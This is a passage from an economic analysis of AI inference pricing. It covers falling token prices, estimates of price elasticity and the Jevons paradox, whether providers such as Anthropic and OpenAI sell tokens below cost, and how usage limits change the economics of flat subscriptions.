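Other estimates also show prices falling, but the rate varies widely with the period and the method. Epoch AI's latest estimate, which Dubach cites, is that the cost of a task at fixed performance falls about 13-fold a year. An earlier Epoch AI study gave a range of 10- to 1,000-fold for the price per token. Gundlach and colleagues think their figure is lower because they count the extra tokens that reasoning models use, leave out the market's first months and include far more models. Zhu's estimate for 2025 and 2026 is a fall of 52% a year, which is only about twofold.

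The MIT researchers also tried to separate the causes. They looked at open-weight models alone, because competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them, and removed the effect of cheaper chips, which they put at 30% a year. Prices still fell about threefold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms. Prices fell faster when they included closed models, by 11.7-fold on the mathematics test compared with 4.7-fold for open-weight models alone. They attribute this gap to competition. If they are right, part of the price fall came from lower seller margins rather than lower costs.

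### The cost of the newest models

The same study found that the cost of running whichever model held the record on a test rose 3- to 18-fold a year. That cost can rise even while prices fall. In the researchers' example, the price of inference falls tenfold, but a further 1% gain in performance takes a hundred times as much inference, so the best result costs ten times as much. On the science questions, performance improved only about half as fast when the researchers held the cost of the test constant.

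Agents have the same effect. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* explains that training by trial and error has taught models to use longer outputs well, and that many of the harder tasks they can now do take more steps.

Revenue depends on whether customers stick with the same level of capability as it gets cheaper or move up to better models. In 2025 they mostly moved up. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that the price of a model as capable as GPT-4 had fallen about a thousandfold in two years. Yet throughout 2025, customers on OpenRouter paid close to $1 per million input tokens and between $2 and $4 per million output tokens. Developers of closed models usually kept a model's price the same for as long as they sold it, and charged about the same for its successor.

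That pattern weakened in 2026. The average price that Ramp's customers paid fell by 41% between March and September. Ramp reports that some of them now set cheaper models as the company-wide default because they find standard models good enough. But frontier models still accounted for 69.5% of spending in October, up from 67.7% in September (Kharazian, 2026, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*).

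Developers have also cut list prices. YipitData, which sells data to investors, records a 67% cut when Anthropic launched Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Opus 5.5 costs 20% less than Opus 5, and OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%. SnipVote's *Ramp data shows AI spending stalling just as Anthropic nears its IPO* (2026), an AI-written summary of a TechCrunch article, reports that OpenAI halved the price of GPT-6. It also reports that Anthropic, in its stock market filing, attributes about $600 million of lost revenue growth to price cuts. That figure would be direct evidence of what price cuts cost a seller, but an AI-written summary is a weak source.

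Gartner forecast in August that the inference cost of an agent's multi-step job will rise more than fivefold through 2028, which implies that growing complexity will raise costs more than cheaper tokens lower them. Gartner argues that better efficiency contributes to the rise because it makes more powerful and more expensive models practical to use. Sending a task to a reasoning agent already costs the provider at least five times as much as a basic chatbot exchange.

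If the cost of a job rises fivefold between August 2026 and the end of 2028, it will roughly double every year. Gartner also forecasts that the cost per token will fall 90% between 2025 and 2030, which implies a fall of about two-thirds between August 2026 and the end of 2028. For both forecasts to be right, a job would have to use about 15 times as many tokens. Revenue would rise too only if customers paid more for the job, and Gartner warns companies that build AI products not to assume that the job's value will grow in line with its cost.

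### Price elasticity

Price elasticity of demand is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. If the elasticity, e, is the same at every price, a tenfold price cut multiplies the quantity by 10ᵉ and revenue by 10ᵉ⁻¹. The table shows the effect on a seller that starts with $100 million of revenue.

| Elasticity | Tokens sold after the cut | Revenue after the cut |
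|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as many | $32 million |
| 1 | 10 times as many | $100 million |
| 2 | 100 times as many | $1 billion |

In all three cases the seller could announce that token use had soared. Revenue rises only in the last.

OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue would have to grow 20-fold to reach Sommer's $2 trillion a year. If prices fell 90% by 2030 and nothing else changed, that would take an elasticity of 2.3. With an elasticity of 1.1, revenue would grow by only about a quarter, so nearly all of the required growth would have to come from other sources, such as better models or new uses.

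### The Jevons paradox

In 1865 the British economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would increase the country's use of coal. James Watt's engine needed less coal for the same work, which made steam power cheap enough for many more businesses to use, and total coal consumption rose. Many people in the AI industry expect the same of tokens. *Photons = Tokens*, for example, compares falling inference costs to Watt's engine and holds that each tenfold cost reduction expands the market more than tenfold, which amounts to assuming an elasticity above one.

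In this comparison, tokens correspond to the work the engine does, and the computing power and electricity used to produce them correspond to the coal. The paradox arises only if token use grows so much that total computing rises even though each token needs less of it. A rise in token use alone is not enough, because people nearly always use more of something when it gets cheaper.

Suppose a better method halves the computing needed for a token, and providers halve the price. With an elasticity of 0.5, customers buy 41% more tokens, but computing use and spending both fall by 29%. With an elasticity of one, customers buy twice as many tokens, and computing use and spending stay the same. Computing use and spending rise only if the elasticity is above one.

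Tunguz gives an example of each case. Mass production increased the use of artificial light 25,000-fold, yet spending on it stayed flat as a share of the economy. Total spending on copper grew.

### An estimate from OpenRouter

Elasticity is hard to measure because better models usually cost more and also sell more. A simple comparison of prices and sales could make it look as if high prices attract customers. Demirer and colleagues dealt with this by comparing companies that sell the same model.

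The price and usage data come from OpenRouter's website and archived copies of it. The estimate covers only open-weight models, because several companies host each one at different prices. If three companies host the same DeepSeek model and one cuts its price, usage at the other two shows how demand for that model would have moved anyway. Any extra gain by the first company is therefore probably due to its lower price.

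The researchers used 32,539 observations, each covering one model from one provider on one day. They accounted for speed, delay and the length of text each provider accepted. The table gives the estimated elasticities as positive numbers.

| Comparison | Elasticity | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All models on the same date | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| Also allowing for lasting differences between models | 1.08 | 0.19 |
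| Same model on the same date, also allowing for lasting differences between providers | 1.11 | 0.22 |

The first estimate is too low because it ignores quality. The researchers prefer the last, 1.11, at which a tenfold price cut would raise revenue by 29%. But the standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 1.5, so a price cut could also reduce revenue.

Even if the 1.11 figure were exact, it would overstate how much the whole market responds to lower prices, because a provider that cuts its price takes customers from other providers of the same model. For example, if ten providers each sell 100 units and one cuts its price by 10%, it might sell 111, with eight of the 11 extra units coming from competitors. Its sales would rise by 11%, but total sales would rise by only 0.3%. OpenRouter's software also steers requests towards cheaper providers unless the user picks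 one, so some of the measured response reflects that routing rather than customers' decisions.

Demirer and colleagues conclude that a Jevons effect, in which lower prices raise total spending, is unlikely in the short run. They say the response could be larger over several years, because businesses take time to decide how to use AI and daily price changes cannot capture this. Their study therefore does not measure the longer-run elasticity that matters for 2030.

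### Whether agents change the answer

The theoretical paper *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) argues that cheaper tokens change what companies build. In Galileo Research's (2026) summary of the mechanism, companies add deeper reasoning, longer inputs and teams of agents, so each task uses much more computing and the elasticity exceeds one.

Total token use is the number of tasks multiplied by the tokens used per task, so its price elasticity is the sum of the elasticities of the two. Suppose the elasticity is 0.6 for the number of tasks and 0.7 for tokens per task. A tenfold price cut would then lead customers to run about four times as many tasks, with about five times as many tokens each. Token use would rise about 20-fold and revenue would double, even though neither elasticity is above one. These numbers are illustrative, and the real elasticities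 cannot be derived from theory. Customers will redesign their systems to use more tokens per task only if the better results are worth more than the extra tokens cost.

*The Headless Firm* (2026) agrees that cheaper tokens increase the demand for reasoning, but gives a reason the increase could be small. When an agent signs a contract or moves money, the expected cost of its mistakes can be far larger than the cost of its tokens. If tokens make up 10% of the full cost of a task and the elasticity of demand for the task is two, a tenfold fall in token prices reduces the full cost by 9%, and customers run 21% more tasks. If each task uses as many tokens as before, the provider's revenue falls by 88%.

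So far, there is little sign that unsupervised agents drive business demand. Stevens (2026) argues in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* that if they did, companies would use tokens more evenly through the week, and weekend use would be rising. Instead, token use by Ramp's customers is steady on working days and drops sharply at weekends, like their other card spending. This test does not rule out Zhang and Zhang's mechanism, because an agent that an employee starts on Monday morning can make hundreds of calls before lunch.

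### What the growth figures can show

Tunguz estimates much higher elasticities from growth in token use and spending. On Ramp, he reports, token use grew 11.1-fold and spending 4.7-fold while the price fell 43%. On OpenRouter, token use grew 50-fold and spending 21-fold. He concludes that a 1% price cut leads to 4.3% more tokens on Ramp and 6.8% more on OpenRouter.

His price figure does not match the other two. Dividing 4.7 by 11.1 gives 0.42, a price fall of 58%. For large changes, the usual formula divides the logarithm of the growth in volume by the logarithm of the fall in price:

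e = ln(11.1) ÷ ln(1 ÷ 0.42) = 2.8

The formula gives Tunguz's figure of 4.3 if the price fell by 43%. The same correction reduces the OpenRouter figure from 6.8 to 4.5. Tunguz's chart for the longer period since January 2025 has a similar discrepancy. It shows the price falling to 46% of its starting level, but spending grew 28.8-fold and volume 84.8-fold, which implies a fall to 34%.

Even with the arithmetic corrected, these numbers are not elasticities, because the formula attributes all of the growth to lower prices. During the same period, models became much better, agents spread and more businesses started using AI. Each of these would have raised token use even at constant prices. The table divides the 11.1-fold growth on Ramp between lower prices and other causes under different assumed elasticities.

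| True elasticity | Growth due to lower prices | Growth due to everything else |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5-fold | 7.2-fold |
| 1 | 2.4-fold | 4.7-fold |
| 2 | 5.6-fold | 2.0-fold |
| 2.8 | 11.1-fold | None |

Every row fits the data equally well. If the elasticity is 0.5, spending would have grown 7.2-fold had prices stayed the same, so the price cuts reduced spending. If it is two, spending would only have doubled without the cuts. Only the last row, which assumes that better models and new uses add nothing, is hard to believe.

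The average price also depends partly on which models customers choose, as Tunguz acknowledges.

He also cites Anthropic, whose quarterly sales growth rose from 48% to 132% after Opus 4.5 reduced the cost of a task. He takes this to imply an elasticity well above one, but Opus 4.5 was also more capable than earlier models, so price and quality changed together.

Better models do not always raise total demand immediately. Demirer and colleagues found that most of the major releases they examined on OpenRouter caused no unusual jump in total token use. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took nearly all of its early use from the previous Sonnet. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was fast and cheap but not at the frontier, seemed to expand the market. The researchers could not separate the effect of a release from the effects of other events at the same time, and a new capability may take months to change what businesses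 build.

Single-month figures leave less time for models and habits to change. Ramp's average price fell 21% in the month before Kharazian's November report, while AI spending rose 1.65% in October. If both figures covered the same weeks, volume rose about 29%, and the formula gives 1.07. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that token use rose 79% from October, average prices fell 39% and spending rose 8%, which gives about 1.2. Both results are close to the OpenRouter estimate and far below Tunguz's.

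These figures are still imperfect measurements. EconoTimes mentions higher use of two inexpensive Chinese models, so part of that price fall comes from customers choosing cheaper models. It also doesn't name its data source. It puts October's spending growth at 40%, against Ramp's 1.65%, so the two sets of figures must cover very different customers.

Spending by department on Ramp shows both effects. Engineering teams use more AI than in the summer but spend less on it, as one would expect if their demand has an elasticity below one. Customer support grew from 0.8% of spending in June to 13.3% in October. Kharazian suspects that companies are putting AI into customer service chatbots, a new use that may have depended on lower prices, better models or both. He expects this work to go mostly to cheaper models.

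The reason spending rises matters for forecasting, though not for repaying the investment in data centres. Growth that comes from better models will slow if progress slows, however cheap tokens become.

### What would settle the question

A randomised experiment would be the most convincing test of whether lower prices raise spending. A provider could offer the same model at different prices to randomly chosen customers and compare how much each group spends on AI, including purchases from other companies. Without those purchases, spending by customers who merely switched providers would be counted as new demand. The experiment would also have to run for several quarters, so that customers had time to redesign their systems.

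If the provider halved the price, total spending would fall by 13% with an elasticity of 0.8, rise by 7% with an elasticity of 1.1, and double with an elasticity of 2. The first two outcomes could be hard to tell apart because 1% of businesses account for 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive from Ramp's customers. A few large companies in one group could outweigh the effect of price, so the provider would need to pair customers of similar size before assigning them to groups.

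A staggered price cut would be more practical. A provider could lower the price in one country, or for one group of customers, a few months before the rest and leave the model unchanged. Customers still paying the old price would show how much spending would have grown without the cut.

Existing records might already allow a rougher version. When OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, prices fell much more for companies that relied on it than for companies that used other models. Ramp can see what each customer pays different AI vendors, so it could compare total AI spending in the two groups before and after the cut. However, Luna's users may have been unusually sensitive to price, and Anthropic cut its own prices at about the same time, which would make the comparison less reliable.

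## Whether providers sell tokens below cost

Price cuts can raise spending only while providers can afford them. Critics of the AI industry argue that providers have sold tokens below cost and that investors have covered the losses. If so, much of the demand could disappear when prices rise to cover the full cost.

Ed Zitron argues in *AI's Economics Don't Make Sense* that providers sell tokens below cost. His main example is GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant. In October 2023 The Wall Street Journal reported that individuals paid $10 a month for it, while Microsoft was losing more than $20 a month on the average user. Later plans sold a fixed number of requests, so a quick question and a coding session lasting several hours could cost the customer the same. One user calculated that a single request had used about $11 of tokens. GitHub said it had "absorbed much of the escalating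 inference cost" and announced that from June 2026 a $19 plan would include $19 of tokens.

Zitron thinks AI companies wrongly bet that customers would become too dependent to leave when prices rose, and that costs would fall. He says reasoning models use so many tokens that serving a subscriber became more expensive instead. He adds that flat fees made the product look better, because subscribers tolerate a failed attempt that costs nothing extra but might not tolerate one that adds $15 to the bill. If he is right, years of growth at flat prices are weak evidence of how much people would buy at a price that covered the cost.

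Most of Anthropic's revenue, however, already comes from customers who pay for what they use rather than from flat subscriptions. Metered services earned the company $26.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or 79% of its revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Subscriptions earned $6.9 billion.

### Three meanings of "below cost"

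A price may be too low to cover the direct cost of serving the customer. It may cover that cost but not the added cost of training. Or it may cover both but not give the owners of the data centres an adequate return.

Selling more tokens can help cover a provider's training costs only if the tokens sell for more than they cost to serve. Suppose a provider sells $10 billion of tokens that cost $4 billion to serve, and spends $9 billion on training. It loses $3 billion. If it sells twice as many tokens at the same price and serving cost per token, and its training spending stays the same, it makes a profit of $3 billion. But if the original $10 billion of tokens had cost $11 billion to serve, doubling sales would have doubled the loss on serving them, from $1 billion to $2 billion.

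A price that covers serving and training but doesn't repay the data centres can last for years because the chips are already in place, though owners would stop buying new ones.

Sommer thinks providers' direct margins on tokens are reasonable but disappear after the cost of training and expansion.

### What a token costs to serve

Outsiders estimate the direct cost by dividing the cost of an hour of chip time by the number of tokens the chips serve in that hour:

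cost per token = H ÷ (3,600 × T × u)

H is the hourly cost of the chips, T is the number of tokens they can produce per second at full load, and u is utilisation, the share of that capacity in use.

Epoch AI's calculation of the world's inference capacity provides a value for T. Epoch AI models a rack of 72 Nvidia chips running Kimi K2.6 for requests with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. For each output token, the rack must fetch 500 gigabytes of trained parameters from memory, which takes just under a thousandth of a second. A single customer using the rack would therefore receive about 1,150 tokens a second. If 100 customers shared each fetch, the rack would produce about 109,000 tokens a second in total, and with 870 customers about 670,000. Adding more customers would not increase the total further, because the chips' calculating speed becomes the limit. After comparing its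 model with runs on real chips, Epoch AI puts the realistic rate at 400,000 tokens a second.

The value of H has to be assumed, and the example below uses a rent of $4 per chip-hour, or $288 an hour for a rack of 72 chips. Nvidia quotes $5 million for a rack, and buildings and power equipment add about 50% to that. If the chips last five years and the rest lasts twenty, an owner who wants a 10% return needs about $2.60 per chip-hour before paying for electricity, repairs and staff.

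At full load, the rack produces 1.44 billion output tokens an hour, so a million output tokens cost 20 cents. Each output token comes with eight input tokens, so the cost per million tokens, counting both input and output, is about 2 cents. Long requests are far more expensive. Epoch AI estimates that the same chips produce only about a fortieth as many output tokens when each request has 128,000 input tokens.

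| | Short requests | Long requests |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output tokens per request | 8,000 and 1,000 | 128,000 and 1,000 |
| Output tokens a second per rack | 400,000 | About 10,000 |
| Cost per million output tokens, rack always busy | $0.20 | $8.00 |
| Cost per million tokens of all kinds, rack always busy | $0.02 | $0.06 |
| Cost per million tokens of all kinds, rack 30% busy | $0.07 | $0.21 |

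Utilisation matters because a provider pays the same rent whether its chips are busy or idle. If it rents enough capacity for its busiest hour, it also pays for chips that sit idle at night.

Caching lowers the provider's costs. In Epoch AI's model of a short request, reading the prompt takes about three times as much calculation as writing the response, and caching avoids most of that reading. Costs fall by less than the amount of calculation does, because the chips still have to fetch the cached data from memory for every new token.

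Ramp's customers paid an average of 68 cents per million tokens in September, more than three times the highest cost in the table for tokens of all kinds. But leading models are probably larger than Kimi K2.6. A model four times as expensive to run would cost about 83 cents per million tokens on long requests with the rack 30% busy. That is more than the 48 cents OpenAI earned from Ramp's customers and just under Anthropic's 90 cents. With the rack 60% busy, the cost would fall to 41 cents, less than either company earned. Providers therefore seem unlikely to be selling metered tokens below direct cost, but this estimate can't rule it out.

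Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI earns a gross margin of 50% on its GPT models, while Kimi's developer, Moonshot, sells close to cost. Moonshot charges $4 per million output tokens. The guess about Kimi is therefore hard to reconcile with the example's 20 cents unless most requests are long or Moonshot's chips are much slower or less fully used than in the example.

The assumed rent includes a return for the chips' owner. A provider whose prices exceed these costs is therefore also helping to recover the cost of the data centre, as long as rents hold and the chips stay busy. Investors face more risk from chips standing idle later than from today's price per token.

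### Anthropic's revenue and costs

Anthropic's accounts provide more direct evidence. The company published a prospectus, the document required before a public sale of shares, on 26 October 2026 and added its third-quarter results a week later. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives the exact figures. The compute costs below come from *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) and *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026), and the adjusted margins from *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

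| | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | $2.08 | $1.72 |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

Anthropic blames the operating loss mainly on two items. It rented $5 billion of computing capacity at short notice, which "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts. It also recorded a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' charitable donations. Without that charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8% of revenue. The adjusted margin is higher because it also leaves out $1.07 billion of share-based pay, which is a real cost to shareholders.

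The fall in revenue per dollar of compute could be temporary, because Anthropic expects to replace the $5 billion of short-term capacity with cheaper long-term supply as new data centres open. If multi-year contracts had supplied that capacity for a third less, the ratio would have been about $2.06, almost the same as in the second quarter. The one-third saving is an assumption, since Anthropic does not give the size of the premium for short-term capacity.

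Nolan confirms from the filing that price cuts and contractual discounts reduced revenue growth between the two quarters by about $600 million. Without them, quarterly growth would have been about 52% instead of 47%.

Of Anthropic's $23.3 billion net loss, $21.9 billion came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments as the company's own valuation rose. The loss therefore has little to do with token prices, although *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) attributes it largely to computing costs.

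### What the 85% margin measures

Palazzolo, in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, gives a much higher figure of 85%, which appears to be Anthropic's gross margin for the first half of 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports revenue of $16.28 billion and a cost of $2.4 billion for serving tokens to customers. The difference is 85% of revenue.

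Kahn also gives $9.7 billion for computing used in research and development, but that figure seems more likely to be the total for all compute. If it came on top of the $2.4 billion, Anthropic would have spent about $6.5 billion on compute in the first quarter, well over its $4.7 billion of revenue, whereas Tully reports that revenue had overtaken compute costs by then. If the $9.7 billion is the total, Anthropic spent about 15 cents of each dollar of revenue on serving customers, 45 cents on other compute and nearly 45 cents on staff and everything else, which left an operating loss of about 4 cents.

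Anthropic's gross margin depends on how it divides compute between serving customers and everything else. If the $2.4 billion excludes free users' requests, the margin on all the tokens Anthropic serves is lower than 85%. But even if half of the other compute went to serving free users, direct costs would be 37% of revenue, leaving a margin of 63%.

Brad DeLong, reconstructing the reasoning of outside analysts, reports their estimate that Anthropic's gross margin on inference rose from about 38% to over 70% within a year. By that estimate, Anthropic does not on average sell tokens below the direct cost of serving them.

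Zitron estimates that subscribers could use $8 to $13.50 of tokens for every dollar they paid, but he appears to value the tokens at list prices, which include Anthropic's margin. If direct costs are 15% of the list price, serving those tokens costs $1.20 to $2.03 per dollar paid. Anthropic would still lose money on the heaviest subscribers, but much less than his figures imply.

Revenue per dollar of compute is calculated using compute for both training and serving, so it is not a gross margin. Treating it as one would give a margin of 52% in the second quarter (1 − 1 ÷ 2.08) and 42% in the third. If Anthropic doubled its training budget and served customers as before, the ratio would fall but its gross margin would not change. The ratio also leaves out salaries and other overheads, so a figure above $1 does not guarantee a profit.

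Anthropic's revenue is better evidence on whether prices cover training. Lorica (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO* that the company earned about 40 cents in revenue for every dollar it spent on compute in early 2025, far too little to pay for serving and training together. By the second quarter of 2026, revenue covered both, along with Anthropic's other operating costs.

Anthropic cannot treat training as a one-off expense. Models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of its third-quarter revenue, according to Lorica, so a company that stopped training would soon have little to sell at full price. A growing company's accounts are also hard to interpret, because its current revenue comes from models trained on a smaller budget, while its current training costs are for models that will earn money later.

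Investors have so far covered only modest losses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion at the end of June. The company had therefore spent only about $10 billion more than it had earned since its founding, and its operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of 2026.

### Payments that Anthropic owes whether or not demand grows

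Anthropic's future costs are much larger than its past losses. Its compute commitments and other contracts totalled $895.4 billion in the November filing. According to EconoTimes, $69.8 billion is due in the twelve months to September 2027 and about $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. Almost all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045. Other contracts without fixed dollar amounts could add $150 billion to $175 billion.

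Much of this is recent. Purchase commitments, which are only part of the total, were about $314 billion in the third quarter, up from $55 billion nine months earlier (Deutscher, 2026, *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*).

Anthropic would owe most of the money it has committed to infrastructure even if demand fell. Tully counts seven infrastructure contracts worth $630 billion in the October filing, and $441 billion (70%) of that is non-cancellable. The November total includes $213.8 billion in arrangements that Anthropic can terminate or whose starting conditions it has yet to meet. The other 76% has no such terms, although not all of those contracts require payment for unused capacity.

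Anthropic's customers have promised much less in return. Many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, and in June Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, according to Kahn. The company now offers large customers lower token prices if they sign non-cancellable, multi-year contracts with a minimum spend.

At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue would total $68 billion over a year, slightly less than the payments due over the next twelve months. From October 2027 to the end of 2030, the payments average about $116 billion a year. To earn $1.72 for every dollar of these payments, Anthropic would need $200 billion of revenue a year, about three times its present rate. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) also concludes that annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

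Revenue would triple in less than nine months if it kept growing by 47% a quarter. But Williams also thinks demand for Claude Code and Anthropic's other products may be close to saturation. Anthropic would then have to pay for chips it could not fully use, and a price that covers its costs today would no longer cover them.

These contracts provide income for data centre owners. Anthropic paid 58% of its third-quarter revenue to suppliers of compute and infrastructure, nearly double the 30% of AI revenue that Gartner expects to reach data centre owners. The comparison is loose because Gartner's AI revenue figure also includes the revenue of companies that build applications on models. The owners' return also depends on Anthropic staying solvent until the contracts end.

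### OpenAI and the cost of free users

OpenAI is privately owned and publishes no comparable accounts. If Epoch AI's guess of a 50% gross margin applied to all of OpenAI's annualised revenue of about $50 billion, the company would have $25 billion a year left for training, staff and free users. That guess is weak evidence, and even AI companies have found their own gross margins hard to predict. According to Muppidi, in *Why OpenAI, Anthropic Missed Their Own Gross Margin Forecasts*, both companies had expected higher margins than they achieved.

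The cost of free users depends mostly on what they do. Suppose a chatbot has a billion free users who each use 100,000 tokens a month, which Altman considers roughly the worldwide average. At 7 cents per million tokens, the cost of short requests in the example above, serving them would cost less than $100 million a year. If they used ten times as many tokens, on a model that cost four times as much per token to run, serving them would cost roughly $3.5 billion a year. ChatGPT's advertising, which had annualised revenue of $3 billion in early December, would nearly cover that.

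Providing free agents would cost much more than providing free chat. If each of the billion users had an agent attempt one 72,000-token office task a day, at 83 cents per million tokens, the cost would exceed $20 billion a year. A provider can afford to give chat away for a long time, but it has to limit agent use or charge for it.

Companies that resell tokens can sell at a loss even when the model developer does not. The Information reports that Cursor, an AI coding start-up, had a gross margin of minus 23% in the quarter ending in January, so it paid $1.23 in direct costs for every dollar of revenue. Some start-ups also record part of their inference bill as marketing, which improves their gross margin without changing the total loss.

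When such a company buys tokens from a model developer, its investors' money appears in the developer's accounts as ordinary metered revenue. Zitron's argument is strongest here, because this demand could shrink if investors stopped paying for it. Cursor alone is too small to matter much. Even at its later annualised revenue of $2.7 billion, a 23% shortfall would be about $0.6 billion a year, or 1% of Anthropic's revenue.

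### Discounts from suppliers that are also investors

A developer's costs can look low if a supplier charges it less than the market price. Amazon and Google both sell computing to Anthropic and own shares in it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the main holders of one class of its non-voting shares as "strategic business partners".

If a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer that spends the money renting the cloud company's chips, the cash returns to the cloud company as revenue, and it has in effect accepted shares as payment for computing. It has received the full price if the shares keep their value, but has given the computing away if they become worthless.

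A cloud company that owns 10% of a developer and gives it an explicit discount gets back, through its stake, only about 10 cents of every dollar it takes off the bill. It therefore needs another reason to offer the discount, such as the prospect that the developer will design its software around the cloud company's chips for years. Large buyers also get discounts from suppliers that own none of their shares.

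Even if Anthropic buys compute at a large discount, its gross margin would be high at full price. If the $2.4 billion it spent on compute to serve customers in the first half of 2026 was half the market price, its margin at full price would have been 71%. A discount would matter much more to its ability to pay for training. If it bought all $9.7 billion of its compute at a 20% discount, the full price would have been $12.1 billion, and its operating loss would have been $3.1 billion instead of $0.7 billion. The gap between Anthropic's long-term and short-term compute prices is not a measure of any such discount, because it also includes the normal reward for ordering early and the premium for scarce chips.

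Suppliers can also help by taking on risk. Dina describes a new company, funded by three banks and the investment firm Blackstone, that will buy Broadcom's chips and lease them to Anthropic from 2027. Broadcom has agreed to absorb losses on the $63 billion deal if Anthropic defaults, so lenders should accept a lower interest rate. If the guarantee reduced the rate by two percentage points on the full amount, it would save about $1.3 billion a year without any change in chip prices. Broadcom sells more chips, but if Anthropic defaulted because demand for AI had collapsed, Broadcom would have to cover the losses when the chips were worth little to anyone else.

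### When selling at a loss makes sense

Businesses sometimes sell below cost on purpose, most often to win customers who will stay. Suppose a provider loses $10 a month on each subscriber for a year, or $120 in total, then raises the price and earns $10 a month on each. If 2% of subscribers leave each month after the rise, the average one stays another 50 months and earns the provider $500. If 20% leave each month, the average one stays five months and earns it only $50. The provider breaks even if about 8% leave each month.

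The second reason is that costs fall with time and experience. A provider that charges 20% less than its present cost would break even in about six months without raising prices if costs fell by 37% a year, the rate Gartner's forecast implies. Zitron objects that serving a subscriber now costs more because agents and reasoning models use more tokens. Selling below cost works better with metered pricing, where customers pay for the additional tokens, but only if competition does not push prices down as quickly as costs.

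A new provider can also gain by attracting enough users to fill its batches. In Epoch AI's model, a rack with 100 customers produces about a sixth as many tokens as one with 870. But a few thousand simultaneous users are enough to fill several racks, so the need to fill batches cannot justify losses at a company with millions of customers.

Raising prices later works only if customers can't easily leave, and many can. Cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Lorica, and these companies also offer rival models. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), Mill's chief executive, Matt Rogers, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential and, frankly, escalating".

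So far, though, few of Anthropic's customers seem to have left. Its net revenue retention was about 900% in September, meaning that customers from a year earlier were together spending about nine times as much, even after accounting for those who had cut back or left. But Anthropic's models were improving quickly and the whole market was booming, so the figure is a poor guide to how customers would react to higher prices.

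The OpenRouter study is a better test. If switching took no effort, a company that charged 10% more than its rivals for the identical model would lose almost all its business. Demirer and colleagues' elasticity of 1.11 implies that it loses only about 10% within days. Customers appear slow to switch even to the same model on the same website, though they might well do so over several months.

With an elasticity of 1.1, a provider that raised its price by 25% would sell 22% fewer tokens, but its revenue would fall by only 2%. It would also save 22% of its serving costs, so its profit would rise. Higher prices would reduce use, as Zitron argues, but investors would be better off. However, a provider that owes rent on its chips whether or not it uses them would save little by selling fewer tokens, except on any capacity it could stop renting at short notice. Anthropic's contracts therefore give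 it a reason to keep its chips in use by keeping prices low if demand disappoints, even if those prices do not cover the rent.

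## How usage limits change the economics of flat subscriptions

A provider that makes money on the average token can still lose money on some subscribers, because a flat fee does not rise with use. Usage limits contain those losses. Anthropic, OpenAI, GitHub and Cursor all redesigned their limits in 2025 and 2026. Critics took the changes as proof that flat fees had never covered the direct cost of serving customers, while optimists took them as a sign that demand exceeded the supply of chips.

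### Why a few subscribers use most of the tokens

Suppose a provider sells a subscription for $100 a month and the same tokens at a metered price of $2 per million. The subscription is cheaper for anyone who needs more than 50 million tokens a month. Someone who needs 1,000 million saves $1,900 by subscribing, while someone who needs 20 million would pay only $40 at the metered price. The flat price therefore attracts the customers who cost the most to serve. Economists call this adverse selection, and health insurers face it when people who expect to fall ill are the most eager to buy cover. Many light users subscribe anyway, because they like a predictable bill or don't know in advance how much they will use.

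A flat price also gives subscribers a reason to run jobs that are worth very little, because the next token costs them nothing. This mattered less when people used chatbots only as fast as they could read and type, but an agent can work all night, and one person can run several at once. In July 2025 Anthropic reported that some users ran its coding agent, Claude Code, "continuously in the background, 24/7" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

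### A worked example

A provider has 100 subscribers who each pay $100 a month, and serving them costs $1 per million tokens. Ninety of them use 20 million tokens a month each, and the other ten use 1,000 million each. The ten heavy users account for 85% of the tokens, and the provider loses $1,800 a month.

The provider then limits each subscriber to 300 million tokens a month. The ninety light users notice no difference, but the ten heavy users lose 700 million tokens each. In the last column of the table, they buy back half of those tokens at $2 per million.

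| | No limit | Limit of 300 million | Limit and metered sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens used | 11.8 billion | 4.8 billion | 8.3 billion |
| Revenue | $10,000 | $10,000 | $17,000 |
| Serving cost | $11,800 | $4,800 | $8,300 |
| Profit | –$1,800 | $5,200 | $8,700 |
| Revenue per million tokens | $0.85 | $2.08 | $2.05 |

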